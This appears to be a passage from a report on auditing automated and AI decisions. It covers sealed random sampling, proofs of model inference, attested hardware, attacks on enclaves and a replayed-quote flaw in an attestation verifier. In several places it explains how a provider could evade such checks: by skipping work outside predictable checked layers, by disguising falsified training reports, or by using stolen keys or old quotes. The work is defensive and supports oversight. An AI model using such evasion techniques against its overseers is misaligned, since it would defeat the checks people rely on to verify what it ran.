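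When the insurer stores more of the outside information that a decision used, the decision repeats more reliably, but a rerun is less likely to turn up a fact that contradicts the claim. To get around this, the regulator can rerun the decision from the stored material to check the insurer and the cloud company, and then check the claim separately by phoning the plumber.

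## Checking a random sample of sealed records

A regulator doesn't have time to rerun the model and phone the plumber for every claim, but it can check ten claims out of 200. If the insurer can't predict which ten, every false record carries some risk of exposure. This works only if the insurer seals its records before anyone chooses the ten.

### Seal first, draw afterwards

For a month with 200 claims, the check could run like this:

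1. The insurer puts the 200 records in a Merkle tree and sends the regulator the root. This seals the records.
2. The regulator confirms that it has accepted this root and will accept no other for that month.
3. Someone then produces a random number that neither side could have known earlier, by rolling dice in public or by taking the next value from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times.
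4. Both sides hash the random number together with the root and use the result as the seed for a public procedure that outputs ten record numbers. Anyone can repeat this step.
5. The insurer opens those ten records and the regulator checks them. A record that the insurer can't or won't open counts as false.

This is called commit-then-sample. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) traces it through several fields. RFC 3797, a published procedure for choosing committee members, fixes the list of candidates before the random inputs exist. Kroll and colleagues proposed a randomness beacon for overseeing automated decisions.

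Each step prevents a particular way of cheating. Without the seal, the insurer could wait for the ten numbers and correct only those records, and the regulator would find nothing wrong even if the other 190 were false. The seal doesn't help if the insurer learns the numbers before it decides the claims, because the insurer can then handle those ten claims honestly and cheat on the rest. The rule about unopened records stops the insurer from blaming a disk failure whenever one of the ten records is false.

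The sample must depend on the random number as well as the root, because the insurer controls the root. If the sample came from the root alone, the insurer could change the salt on one record, get a new root and see which ten records come up. If five of the 200 are false, a random sample of ten misses all five 77% of the time, so the insurer would usually find a sample with no false records on its first or second try. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies the method to the output of language models, notes that such a draw is reproducible but that the party that chose the data can predict it. It therefore has an outside service record exactly one set of commitments before the auditor supplies a fresh random number. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI training, adds a beacon value or a blockchain hash that appears only after the provider has posted its commitments.

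The regulator could also pick the ten claims privately. That would keep the insurer from predicting the selection, but a bribed inspector could pick ten clean records and nobody else could tell. A public seed lets homeowners and journalists repeat the draw.

### The stolen inspection lists at KPMG

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of accounting firms' audits of public companies. It selects most of them through confidential analysis rather than at random, and keeps the list secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections of KPMG, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits.

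According to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB in 2015, and he brought the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. A partner had him review the workpapers, the files in which auditors document their work, for one of those audits. Nobody appears to have changed any workpapers in response to the list, and KPMG, under its own policy, had already locked the files for all but two of the audits.

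In 2016 senior staff obtained the new list and oversaw a programme to revise workpapers after KPMG had issued the audit reports. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially. Staff got the list again in 2017, but others in the firm found out and reported it before anyone could change the files. KPMG agreed to pay $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

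The difference between 2015 and 2016 is some evidence that locking files limits the damage from a leaked list, but it comes from one firm, which could lift its own lock in special circumstances. The 2015 list still helped KPMG, because staff could prepare their answers to the inspectors' questions. If the sample had been drawn publicly after the files were sealed, there would have been no list for Sweet to take.

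### The chance of finding a false record

Let N be the number of sealed records, k the number of false ones and s the number the regulator checks. Assume that checking a false record always exposes it.

Write C(n, s) for the number of ways to choose s things from n. The regulator is equally likely to draw any of the C(N, s) possible samples. A sample misses every false record only if all its members come from the N − k true ones, and there are C(N − k, s) samples like that. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

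P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

With N = 200, s = 10 and k = 1, this is just 10/200, or 5%. For k = 5, it's easiest to imagine placing the false records one at a time. The first avoids the ten checked positions with probability 190/200, the second with probability 189/199, and so on:

(190/200) × (189/199) × (188/198) × (187/197) × (186/196) ≈ 0.7717

So the chance of finding at least one is 22.83%. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses the same formula and also calculates how many checks are needed for a 90% chance.

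| False records among 200 | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 41 |
| 20 | 66.02% | 21 |

For five false records, 73 checks fall just short at 89.97%, and 74 give 90.37%.

Sampling therefore finds widespread cheating with few checks but rarely finds a single targeted fraud. The difference is greater in large collections. In a collection of a million records, a regulator needs about 230 checks for a 90% chance of finding a false record if 1% are false, but 900,000 checks for the same chance if only one is.

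A small sample can also come back clean when many records are false. If 50 of the 200 records were false, ten checks would find none of them about 5% of the time. The chance of detection is lower than the formula implies when a check can miss a false record. For example, rerunning the model would not reveal that an invoice was forged.

A rare check can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses L if the regulator catches it. Cheating loses money on average when

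L / G > (1 − P) / P

Xia and colleagues calculate that the penalty must exceed 19 times the total gain from cheating when one record is false, 3.38 times when five are false and 1.45 times when ten are false. If the insurer saves €4,200 by falsifying one refusal, the penalty has to exceed €79,800. Falsifying ten refusals saves €42,000, so the total penalty has to exceed about €61,000. A fixed penalty of €80,000 would be high enough in both cases, even though the regulator would miss the single fraud 19 times out of 20.

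The calculation assumes that the regulator can collect the penalty and that the cheat cares only about average profit. An employee who falsifies a record for a friend may not be able to pay €80,000, and an insurer may persuade a court that one false record was a mistake.

A random sample may not include the record of a homeowner who suspects that the insurer altered it. The homeowner needs the regulator to check that specific record. The regulator can do this alongside the random sample, as long as it uses only the sample to estimate how common false records are.

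### Guided sampling in ReplayAudit

Random checks don't use signs of where the cheating might be. ReplayAudit tries to use those signs in audits of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a customer's examples. For example, an insurer might pay an outside company to fine-tune a model on old claims. The company could skip some of the work or change the agreed settings and still deliver a model that seemed to work.

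Training adjusts the model in small steps. At every step, the company records the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions were) and the size of the adjustment, and commits to the complete training state with a salted hash. Every few steps, it also saves a full copy of that state, called a checkpoint. When training ends, the company seals all the records.

The design then takes the next value from drand, a public beacon, and hashes it with the last hash in the chain to choose the steps to check. For each step, the auditor loads an earlier checkpoint, reruns the training from there and requires a bit-for-bit match. In the main prototype, a local program generated the random number after the seal, so outsiders would have to trust that the seal came first.

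The auditor assigns four fifths of the checks to the 15% of steps whose reported figures look most unusual, and the rest at random among the remaining steps. The company reports these figures and could lie about them, so the auditor uses them only to choose which steps to check, and whether a step passes depends on the rerun.

In a full test on a model with 7 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and a skipped adjustment in a run of 100 steps. The auditor drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, and the eighth failed because the recorded size of the adjustment was zero, but the rerun produced about 0.085. The audit stopped there, after about 145 seconds. The training itself took 363 seconds. Checking a tenth of the steps can therefore take far more than a tenth of the work, because the auditor has to load the model and rerun the steps that lead up to each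 chosen one.

They then compared guided sampling with plain random sampling on a smaller model, again with 100 steps. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many checks each method needed to have at least a 90% chance of picking a false step, and timed audits of that size on an honest run. The learning rate is a setting that controls how far each step moves the model.

| Cheating | False steps that looked unusual | Random sampling | Guided sampling | Change in time |
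|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 checks, 265 s | 12 checks, 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 checks, 189 s | 6 checks, 63 s | −67% |
| Adjustment skipped at 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 checks, 265 s | 46 checks, 365 s | +38% |

In the last row, guidance made the audit slower because the skipped steps looked normal, and most checks went to honest steps that happened to look odd.

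An auditor should not expect the savings of 49% and 67% in practice, because Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps they had falsified. A real auditor does not know how many steps are false or how many of those look unusual. All the timings also come from one honest training run.

Guessing wrong could be much worse than a 38% delay. In a run of 200 steps with five raised learning rates, 19 guided checks were enough for a 90% chance of picking one of the five. If the company instead skipped five adjustments that all looked normal, 19 guided checks would have only about an 8% chance of picking one, by the paper's formula. Nineteen plain random checks would have about a 40% chance. Both figures leave out false steps that the auditor might find while rerunning the steps before a chosen one.

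A company can also make its cheating look normal. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reported figures at the false steps with ordinary-looking ones, none of those steps landed in the unusual group, and guided sampling needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for random sampling. Similarly, if the regulator concentrated on refused insurance claims with scores just under 0.80, a dishonest insurer could write down 0.55 instead of 0.79.

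The regulator would be safer deciding first how many purely random checks it needs, and treating guided checks as an extra. That gives up most of the savings in the table, but a cheat who knows the scoring rule can't push the chance of detection below the level the regulator chose.

### Risk-limiting election audits

Election officials can confirm a result from millions of votes by checking a random sample of a few hundred ballots. The sample can be this small because officials only need to check that the reported winner won, which is much easier than checking that every ballot was read correctly.

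A risk-limiting audit checks the reported result against randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for that result is strong enough or officials have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count if the reported winner lost. It is not the chance that the final result is wrong, which also depends on how likely the machines were to report the wrong winner.

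Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, give an example with 10,000 ballots, of which the machines award 4,000 to the winner and 3,500 to the runner-up. The margin m is 500/10,000, or 5%. With a risk limit of 10%, and if every ballot checked matches the machine's reading of it, the audit can stop after

n = 4.8 / m = 4.8 / 0.05 = 96 ballots

The reasoning behind the detection formula shows why 96 random draws are enough. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the machines must have misread at least 250 ballots, or 2.5% of the total, because moving one vote from the runner-up to the winner changes the gap between them by two. The chance that all 96 draws miss the misread ballots is 0.975^96, or about 9%, which is below the risk limit.

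If the sample contains one ballot on which the machine's error helped the winner by one vote, the audit needs 124 ballots instead of 96. The required sample size depends heavily on the margin and very little on the total number of ballots. At a margin of 0.2%, the audit needs 2,400 ballots even if the sample contains no errors.

These small samples require a separate machine reading for each ballot, which officials must finalize before the draw. Sometimes officials can compare only the totals for whole batches. In *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) estimate that with a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, Connecticut would have to check over 500,000 ballots when comparing batches, but about 1,200 when comparing individual ballots.

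Merced County, California, audited two city contests this way in November 2011. Its voting system couldn't report how it had read each ballot, so the county scanned all 7,120 ballots and a doctoral student's software read the images. The auditors posted those readings online before they drew the sample, so anyone could check that the readings didn't change afterwards. The four people present each contributed two digits to the seed. All 198 ballots drawn matched the posted readings, and the software's winners were the same as the official ones.

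The statistics depend partly on the ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each box contains, which officials have to establish separately. Fuller and colleagues note that errors in the manifest about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit, and that the count can't come from the software under suspicion. They estimate that counting every box by hand takes 95–99% of the audit's total time in large states at moderate margins. They propose checking the machines' counts against rough measurements, such as the weight of the ballots, and counting only a sample of boxes exactly.

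The other is the paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody altered, added or lost ballots.

An insurance regulator needs a manifest too, because a random sample can't include a refusal that the insurer never logged. An independent count, such as one based on upload receipts that homeowners send to the regulator, would show that records are missing.

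### Software independence

Paper ballots make these audits possible because they don't depend on the voting machine's software. Rivest and Wack (2006) coined the term "software independence" for voting systems in which an undetected change or error in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, sums up the idea as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Showing that complex software has no serious faults is practically impossible, but people can count paper ballots. If a touch-screen machine keeps only electronic records, a recount adds up the same possibly false records again. Rivest also distinguishes a strong form of software independence, in which officials can correct a wrong result without holding a new election. Paper ballots can provide this because a full hand count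 gives the right answer.

ReplayAudit has no equivalent of the paper ballot. The auditor reruns the training on matching hardware and software, so a bug in that software would produce the same wrong result for the company and the auditor. If the company fails the audit, the insurer learns that the company's records are false but still doesn't have a properly trained model.

For other automated decisions, the question is whether a record exists that the software didn't create and that a person can read without it.

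| Decision | Nearest thing to a paper ballot | What a sample could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | The ballot the voter marked | Whether the reported winner won |
| Reading the total on an invoice | The plumber's own copy | Whether the insurer used the right amount |
| Finding a shortfall at a Post Office branch | The cash in the till, but only half the sum | Little, without independent records of sales |
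| Judging whether a leak was sudden | The damaged ceiling, until someone repairs it | How often adjusters disagree with the model |
| Ranking job applicants | None | Whether the employer applied its stated rule |

The invoice comes closest to a ballot, but only if the regulator uses the plumber's copy. An invoice is only evidence of a repair, whereas a ballot is the vote itself. If the homeowner altered the invoice before uploading it, the regulator can detect the change only by checking the plumber's copy.

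The Post Office case resembles one of Rivest's examples, an electronic list of voters that leaves no paper record of each person who voted. Officials can count the ballots but can't independently check how many there should be. A subpostmaster could likewise count the cash, but the amount it was supposed to match came from Horizon.

Lindeman and Stark note that an election audit assumes each ballot has a correct reading, under rules officials set beforehand. But two adjusters who inspect the same ceiling may honestly disagree about whether the leak was sudden. A regulator could send adjusters to a random sample of homes and measure how often they disagree with the model, but it couldn't treat every disagreement as an error.

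An election audit only has to confirm one outcome, so a few misread ballots don't matter if the right candidate won. A sample of claims can similarly support a statement about the total, such as that the insurer didn't underpay homeowners by more than 1% overall. But each claim is also a decision about one household, and an accurate total doesn't help a household whose claim the insurer wrongly refused.

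Hiring is the hardest case because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. An employer could get some of the missing evidence by having people who haven't seen the model's scores interview a few randomly chosen applicants it rejected. An interview is a much less reliable record than a marked ballot, but it doesn't come from the software that made the decision.

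## Proofs and attested hardware for decisions whose rule or data is secret

Anyone who reruns a decision or checks a sampled record has to see the insurer's model and the homeowner's photographs. The insurer may treat the model as a trade secret, and other people's claims are private. A regulator can demand both, but homeowners and journalists can't, so they have to trust the regulator's result.

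The insurer can answer this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that the insurer applied its rule but doesn't reveal the rule or the evidence. It can also run the model on hardware that signs a statement about the software it runs. A zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computation, while attested hardware requires trust in a chip that its owner may be able to tamper with.

### Three commitments and a proof

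Kroll and colleagues proposed the method for automated decisions in general. On the water-damage claim, with the signed upload receipt added, it would work like this:

1. In March, before any of the claims arrive, the insurer publishes A, a commitment to its scoring model and the 0.80 limit.
2. The homeowner uploads the photograph and invoice. The insurer puts B, a commitment to those files, on the receipt, and gives the homeowner the salt. The homeowner recomputes B to make sure that it matches the files.
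3. The insurer runs the model and refuses the claim. It publishes C, a commitment to the refusal, and gives the homeowner that salt too.
4. The insurer computes a proof that the rule in A, applied to the files in B, gives the outcome in C.
5. Anyone can check the proof against A, B and C. The homeowner knows what is in B and C but learns nothing about the model, and a journalist learns nothing about any of the three.

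If every claimant's proof refers to the same A, the insurer used the same rule for all of them. The proof also removes a weakness of plain commitments, because an insurer that published a meaningless string as A could not produce a valid proof. In a court dispute, a judge can still order the insurer to open A.

The proof doesn't show that the rule is fair. A model that subtracts 0.3 from every claim in a poor district can pass, because the insurer applies it consistently. The model could also contain a list of customers to refuse. Publishing A early limits such targeting. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a corrupt tax authority that first picks the people it wants to audit and then writes a rule that selects them. The insurer can't write its rule to target a homeowner it hadn't thought of in March.

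The proof also does not show that the inputs are true. If the homeowner changed €1,200 to €4,200 before the upload, B is a commitment to the altered invoice, and the proof is still valid.

The insurer can prove some facts about fairness if somebody states them precisely. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The insurer could similarly prove that a different postcode would not have changed the refusal. But this proof wouldn't rule out discrimination through some other input that varies with the postcode.

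If the model makes random choices, the seed has to be among the committed inputs and come from outside the insurer. Kroll and colleagues warn that even then, an organisation that knows the random values in advance can change the order in which it decides cases, so that the people it favours get the values that help them. So the insurer would also have to fix the order before anyone draws the seed.

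### A lottery with hidden entrants

Kroll and colleagues worked through how the proposal would apply to the US diversity visa lottery, which awards about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the State Department favours particular people, and the lottery for 2012 at first produced wrong results because of programming errors. Publishing everything wouldn't resolve these doubts, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could repeat the draw. Applicants also don't want their names made public.

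In the proposed version, the State Department publishes a commitment to its source code long before the draw and a commitment to every application. A public ceremony supplies the random seed. The department then proves that the committed software, run on the committed applications, gives the announced winners.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the department could still add invented applicants and give a winning place to anyone it liked. The proof would be valid because the software treated the invented applicants like the others. They say that preventing this is technically difficult and point to research on secure voting. The insurer has more to gain from leaving real claims unrecorded than from inventing claims, and a proof about recorded claims can't reveal the missing ones either.

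Related proposals deal with secret government decisions. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to surveillance actions, prove that their behaviour is consistent, and compute overall statistics without pooling the underlying data. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes public audits in which both the data and the rules are secret. Such an audit could show that officials obeyed a rule, but the public still couldn't judge whether the rule was acceptable.

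### Turning a decision into equations

Before a proof system can work with a program, software must rewrite the program as a list of equations that hold only if the program ran correctly.

The insurer's three-input formula, s = 0.2 + 0.5a + 0.3b − 0.2m, shows how this works. Proof systems use whole numbers, so the inputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 become 90, 90 and 20, and the score becomes 880 out of 1,000. The equations are:

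- p = 5 × a = 450
- q = 3 × b = 270
- r = 2 × m = 40
- S = 200 + p + q − r = 880
- D = S − 800 = 80

The weights and the limit can stay hidden along with the inputs. The insurer pays if D is zero or more, which takes some work to express because an equation can't directly say "at least". The usual trick is to write D in binary with eight digits:

D = d₀ + 2d₁ + 4d₂ + … + 128d₇, where each d × (d − 1) = 0

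The last condition forces every digit to be 0 or 1. Since 80 is 64 + 16, d₆ and d₄ are 1 and the rest are 0. Proof systems do arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime P, so a score of 780 would make D equal to P − 20. Eight binary digits can't represent a number that large, so the insurer couldn't satisfy the equations.

Software combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials are equal, because checking each equation separately would take too long and reveal the secrets. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the checker picks one of 2^250 points at random, a false claim has less than a 1 in 10^69 chance of passing.

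The insurer must commit to the polynomials before it knows the point, since otherwise it could choose false ones that agree there. Many systems get the point by hashing the commitments. Hashing would be an unsafe way to draw a sample of claims, because the insurer could retry until it got a sample it liked, but here each try has only a 1 in 10^69 chance of success, so retrying is hopeless. The insurer also mixes random values into the polynomials, so their values at that point reveal nothing about the weights or the photograph.

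The same procedure works for a neural network, which mostly computes sums of products. Steps such as turning negative numbers into zero need extra equations like those for the binary digits. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a language model into layers. The provider commits to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next, and proves separately that each layer turned its input into its output. Many machines can prove different layers at once, so the delay depends on the slowest layer rather than on the total. Each layer's proof took up about 6.9 kilobytes in networks with up to 768 numbers per token, the width of a very small language model.

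Language models normally run with decimals that the processor rounds at each step, while a proof covers a version converted to whole numbers. The two versions could give different results for a claim near the limit, so the insurer would need to make its decision with the version it can prove.

### What a full proof costs

zkLLM, a system from 2024, proves every step of a language model's computation, and researchers still use it as a standard of comparison. When Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, tested it on a model with 13 billion parameters, producing a proof took 803 seconds. The model itself took about 10 seconds to run, so the proof took 79 times as long. Checking the proof took four seconds and needed no graphics processor.

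*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check.

At 388 seconds per proof, a machine running continuously could prove about 220 claims a day. An insurer with 2,000 claims a day would need nine or ten such machines, which is expensive but possible. Based on the two results, proving time seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, a proof for a model with 700 billion parameters would take about 11 hours.

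But the insurer doesn't have to prove every claim. Commitments take little computation, so it can publish A, B and C for all claims and produce a proof only when a homeowner complains or a random draw picks the claim. Because the commitments already fix the rule, the files and the outcome, the insurer can't change them before producing the proof. It has to keep the files and the salts, and a regulator would have to treat a missing proof as a failed one. Six minutes of computation is little for a disputed claim of €4,200, and computing time would hardly matter for a rule as simple as the three-input formula.

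Someone might also want proof of how the model got its weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs of training for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers estimated how long these proofs would take by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the times according to each model's size. They also saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other people were using the same machine, so the estimates are weak evidence of how long a complete proof would take on rented hardware.

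### Cheaper checks on part of the computation

Much faster methods exist, but they check only part of the computation. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the network's internal values in a Merkle tree, then opens those along a path through the network. TensorCommitments, by Baser and colleagues, uses polynomials instead of a Merkle tree. The provider commits to the values in every layer, the checker picks some layers, and the provider opens selected values from those layers. The checker recomputes these values and accepts small rounding differences.

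| Method | Parameters | What it checks | Provider's extra time | Data sent | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | Every step | 388 s | 183 KB | 2.4 s |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | Every step | 803 s | 5.5 KB per token | 4.0 s |
| Merkle tree | 7 billion | Values along a path | About 0.006 s | 3.4 MB | 0.012 s |
| TensorCommitments | 13 billion | Values in chosen layers | 0.099 s | 880 bytes | 0.012 s |

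The huge gain in speed comes from assuming a less careful cheat. TensorCommitments caught 96% of the attacks in the main comparison, and Baser and colleagues say plainly that it does not prove that the whole computation was correct. Suppose the checker picks a certain layer a quarter of the time and tests 100 random values in it. If 1% of the layer's values are false, the chance of catching the cheat is

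0.25 × (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 16%

The method will probably catch a provider that runs a cheaper model, because most values in most layers will be wrong. It is less likely to catch a provider that changes one homeowner's outcome, which may require falsifying only a few values. Random samples of claims have the same weakness. The method is therefore better suited to checking a cloud company's general honesty than to settling a single dispute.

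Baser and colleagues also tested providers that knew how the checker chooses layers. The checker could use a fixed list of the layers that most affect the output, choose at random, or mix the two.

| How often the checker uses the fixed list | Undetected attacks that changed the output | All undetected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Half the time | 5.4% | 35.1% |
| Always | 4.0% | 100% |

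The choice of layers to check must be at least partly random, even though the fixed list looks best in the middle column. A cloud company that knew the list could skip the work in all the other layers, save money, and never get caught.

These methods, which need less computation, also do little for secrecy. In TensorCommitments, the checker has the model's weights and the input, and only avoids running the model. The Merkle-tree protocol lets the checker hold just a commitment to the weights, but every proof includes the weights along the path, so someone who collects proofs learns more and more of the model. Neither method would suit an insurer that wants to keep its model secret from claimants.

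TensorCommitments also requires trust in a one-time setup, in which somebody generates secret numbers, uses them to make the public settings, and destroys them. Anyone who kept the numbers could open a commitment to false values. Several parties can reduce this risk by generating the numbers jointly.

### Hardware that signs what it runs

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a part of a processor that protects a program and its data from the rest of the computer. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that an enclave separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the person who controls the data. Intel's versions are SGX, which protects single programs, and TDX, which protects virtual machines. AMD's is SEV-SNP.

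If the insurer wanted to run its secret model on the cloud company's machines, attestation would go roughly like this:

1. The chip maker puts a secret in each processor during manufacture and certifies the attestation key that belongs to it.
2. A regulator or a hired expert examines the scoring software and publishes its hash.
3. The cloud company loads the software into the enclave. The processor hashes what it loaded and encrypts the enclave's memory.
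4. The insurer sends a random number that nobody has used before.
5. The processor signs the software's hash together with that number.
6. The insurer checks the signature, the chip maker's certificate, the hash and the number. If all four are right, it sends the model and the photograph into the enclave over an encrypted connection.

The enclave can also sign A, B and C with each decision, and the signature replaces the slow proof. The software runs in its ordinary form, without turning billions of multiplications into equations. Homeowners can check the signature as easily as the insurer can.

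Attestation would also help where an organisation tests one program and uses another. Kroll and colleagues note that US election officials have often run uncertified updates to voting software to get new features or repairs. The updated program would have a different hash from the certified one.

A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematics and correct software, so it doesn't matter who owns the computer. Attestation works only if the attestation key stays inside the chip.

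### Reading the key from the memory

In 2025, three attacks broke this protection with an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, both worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then extended WireTap to newer servers with DDR5, and called the attack TEE.fail.

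| Attack | What the researchers showed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | They could read and change memory that Intel's SGX was supposed to protect | Under $50 |
| WireTap | They could extract SGX's attestation key | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | They could extract keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

The first two prices come from The Hacker News (2025), and the third comes from its article on TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the WireTap team's parts were easy to find second-hand.

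*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the processors' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who watches the memory can gradually build a dictionary of which encrypted value stands for which data, and Intel describes WireTap as doing this. An earlier version of SGX for ordinary PCs resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. According to *TEE Anchor*, the flaw in current chips can't be fixed without new hardware.

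A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen photograph. With the key, the cloud company could run a cheaper model on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that the approved model was running in an enclave. The signature, certificate, hash and random number would all pass verification. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they took keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, so checking for updates wouldn't have helped. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys can also undermine the similar protection in Nvidia's graphics processors, on which most large models run.

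### When physical attacks can be left out

The chip makers replied that these attacks were outside their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research did not change the company's earlier position on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks.

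Researchers had not always understood the promise this way. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) described a standard threat model for SGX in which only the processor package and the protected program are trusted, and an attacker may tap the connection to the memory. This is evidence of how researchers read the promise at the time, not of what Intel had committed to.

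Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on who has the machine and who might cheat.

| Who holds the machine | Whom the check should catch | Is it reasonable to exclude physical attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| A large cloud company | A hacker, or an insurance employee working remotely | Yes, if the building is well guarded |
| A large cloud company | The cloud company itself | Only if its staff couldn't or wouldn't install a device |
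| The insurer | The insurer | No |
| Strangers paid to run machines at home | Those strangers | No |

*TEE Anchor* argues for the first row on the grounds that an attacker has to install an interposer in the machine itself, which can't be done remotely, and that cloud companies guard their data centres closely.

The second row is harder because attestation is supposed to spare customers from having to trust the cloud company, but the guards who keep interposers out work for that company. A large provider that cheated to save money on one customer's model would risk its whole business, and an attack would probably involve several employees who might talk. Customers therefore have good reason to expect honesty, but they are relying on the company's reputation rather than on the chip.

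A threat model that excludes physical attacks doesn't suit a dispute between a homeowner and an insurer that runs its own servers, because the insurer is the only suspect and has physical access to the machines. The equipment for such an attack costs less than one refused claim of €4,200. The homeowner should ask for a zero-knowledge proof, or for the insurer to run the model on machines held by someone with no stake in the outcome.

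The last row describes some existing systems. Several blockchain networks rely on SGX, including Phala and Secret Network, according to The Hacker News. The WireTap paper found that an attacker could reveal confidential transactions on such networks or collect payments without earning them.

Some attacks can steal a key without physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers first ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts its firmware. They then exploited weak access controls to read the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A cloud company that wanted to cheat could have used the same attack.

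Besides checking attestations, the insurer can limit the damage by rerunning a few randomly chosen claims on its own machines and comparing the results within a tolerance. A cloud company that signs false statements with a stolen key would then risk being caught.

### Old quotes accepted as new

The software that checks attestations can also have faults. Sokolov found one in Project Veraison, an open-source verifier that others can use as a model for their own (*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, August 2026).

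The fault concerns attestation with a TPM, a security chip that holds keys and keeps a running summary of what a computer has loaded. The summary is stored in registers that work like a hash chain. The TPM updates a register by hashing its old value together with the new measurement, so software can't remove a measurement later. On request, the TPM produces a quote, which is a signature over the registers and a random number supplied by the requester. The random number is meant to prevent a stale-evidence attack that reuses an old quote.

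Sokolov wanted to attest to an AI agent's actions as well as to its software. He put a hash of the recorded outcome of one action into a register, had the TPM sign a quote, and sent the quote to Veraison, which already had the expected register values. He then tried three ways of cheating.

| What Sokolov submitted | Veraison's answer | Answer after his fix |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine, current quote | Accepted | Accepted |
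| A quote for a different outcome | Rejected | Not reported |
| A quote with one byte changed | Rejected | Not reported |
| A genuine quote from an earlier session | Accepted | Rejected |

Veraison caught both forgeries but accepted the old quote. Its code for this type of TPM checked the signature and the registers but never compared the random number in the quote with the one it had sent. Veraison also copied the number it had sent into its signed result, so the result looked as if Veraison had compared the two.

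A cloud company could exploit this by running the approved software on Monday, saving the quote, and switching to a cheaper model on Tuesday. Monday's quote would still pass as long as the key and expected values stayed the same.

Sokolov's fix adds one line of code that extracts the random number from the quote and a short rule that compares it with the expected one. With the fix, Veraison accepted a quote in its own session and rejected an identical copy in a new one. He also read, but did not run, the code for four other types of hardware. One, which also uses a TPM, also lacked the comparison, and the other three made it.

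All the tests used a TPM simulated in software, so they provide no evidence about the security of real TPMs. Sokolov's threat model also excludes stolen keys and physical attacks. The simulation hardly affects the finding about old quotes, because the comparison was missing from Veraison, which would have run the same code on a real chip's quote.

Veraison was able to reject the different outcome because Sokolov had supplied the register values for the true outcome beforehand. In ordinary use, nobody knows the outcome of a claim in advance, so the verifier would have to compare the quote with the stored record. That comparison would reveal later changes to the record, but not an outcome that was false from the start.

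Sokolov reported the gap to the project on 28 June. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that extracts the number and adds tests with old quotes, and a maintainer approved it. According to Sokolov, the change leaves out the rule that compares the two numbers, so people who use Veraison with these chips should add it themselves. They can then test the result by saving a valid quote and resubmitting it in a new session.

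## Auditability when the audited party can change its answers

Proofs and attestation work only if the operator builds them into its system. An auditor who has neither usually conducts a black-box audit, which means sending test cases to the system and studying the decisions it returns without seeing the model that makes them.

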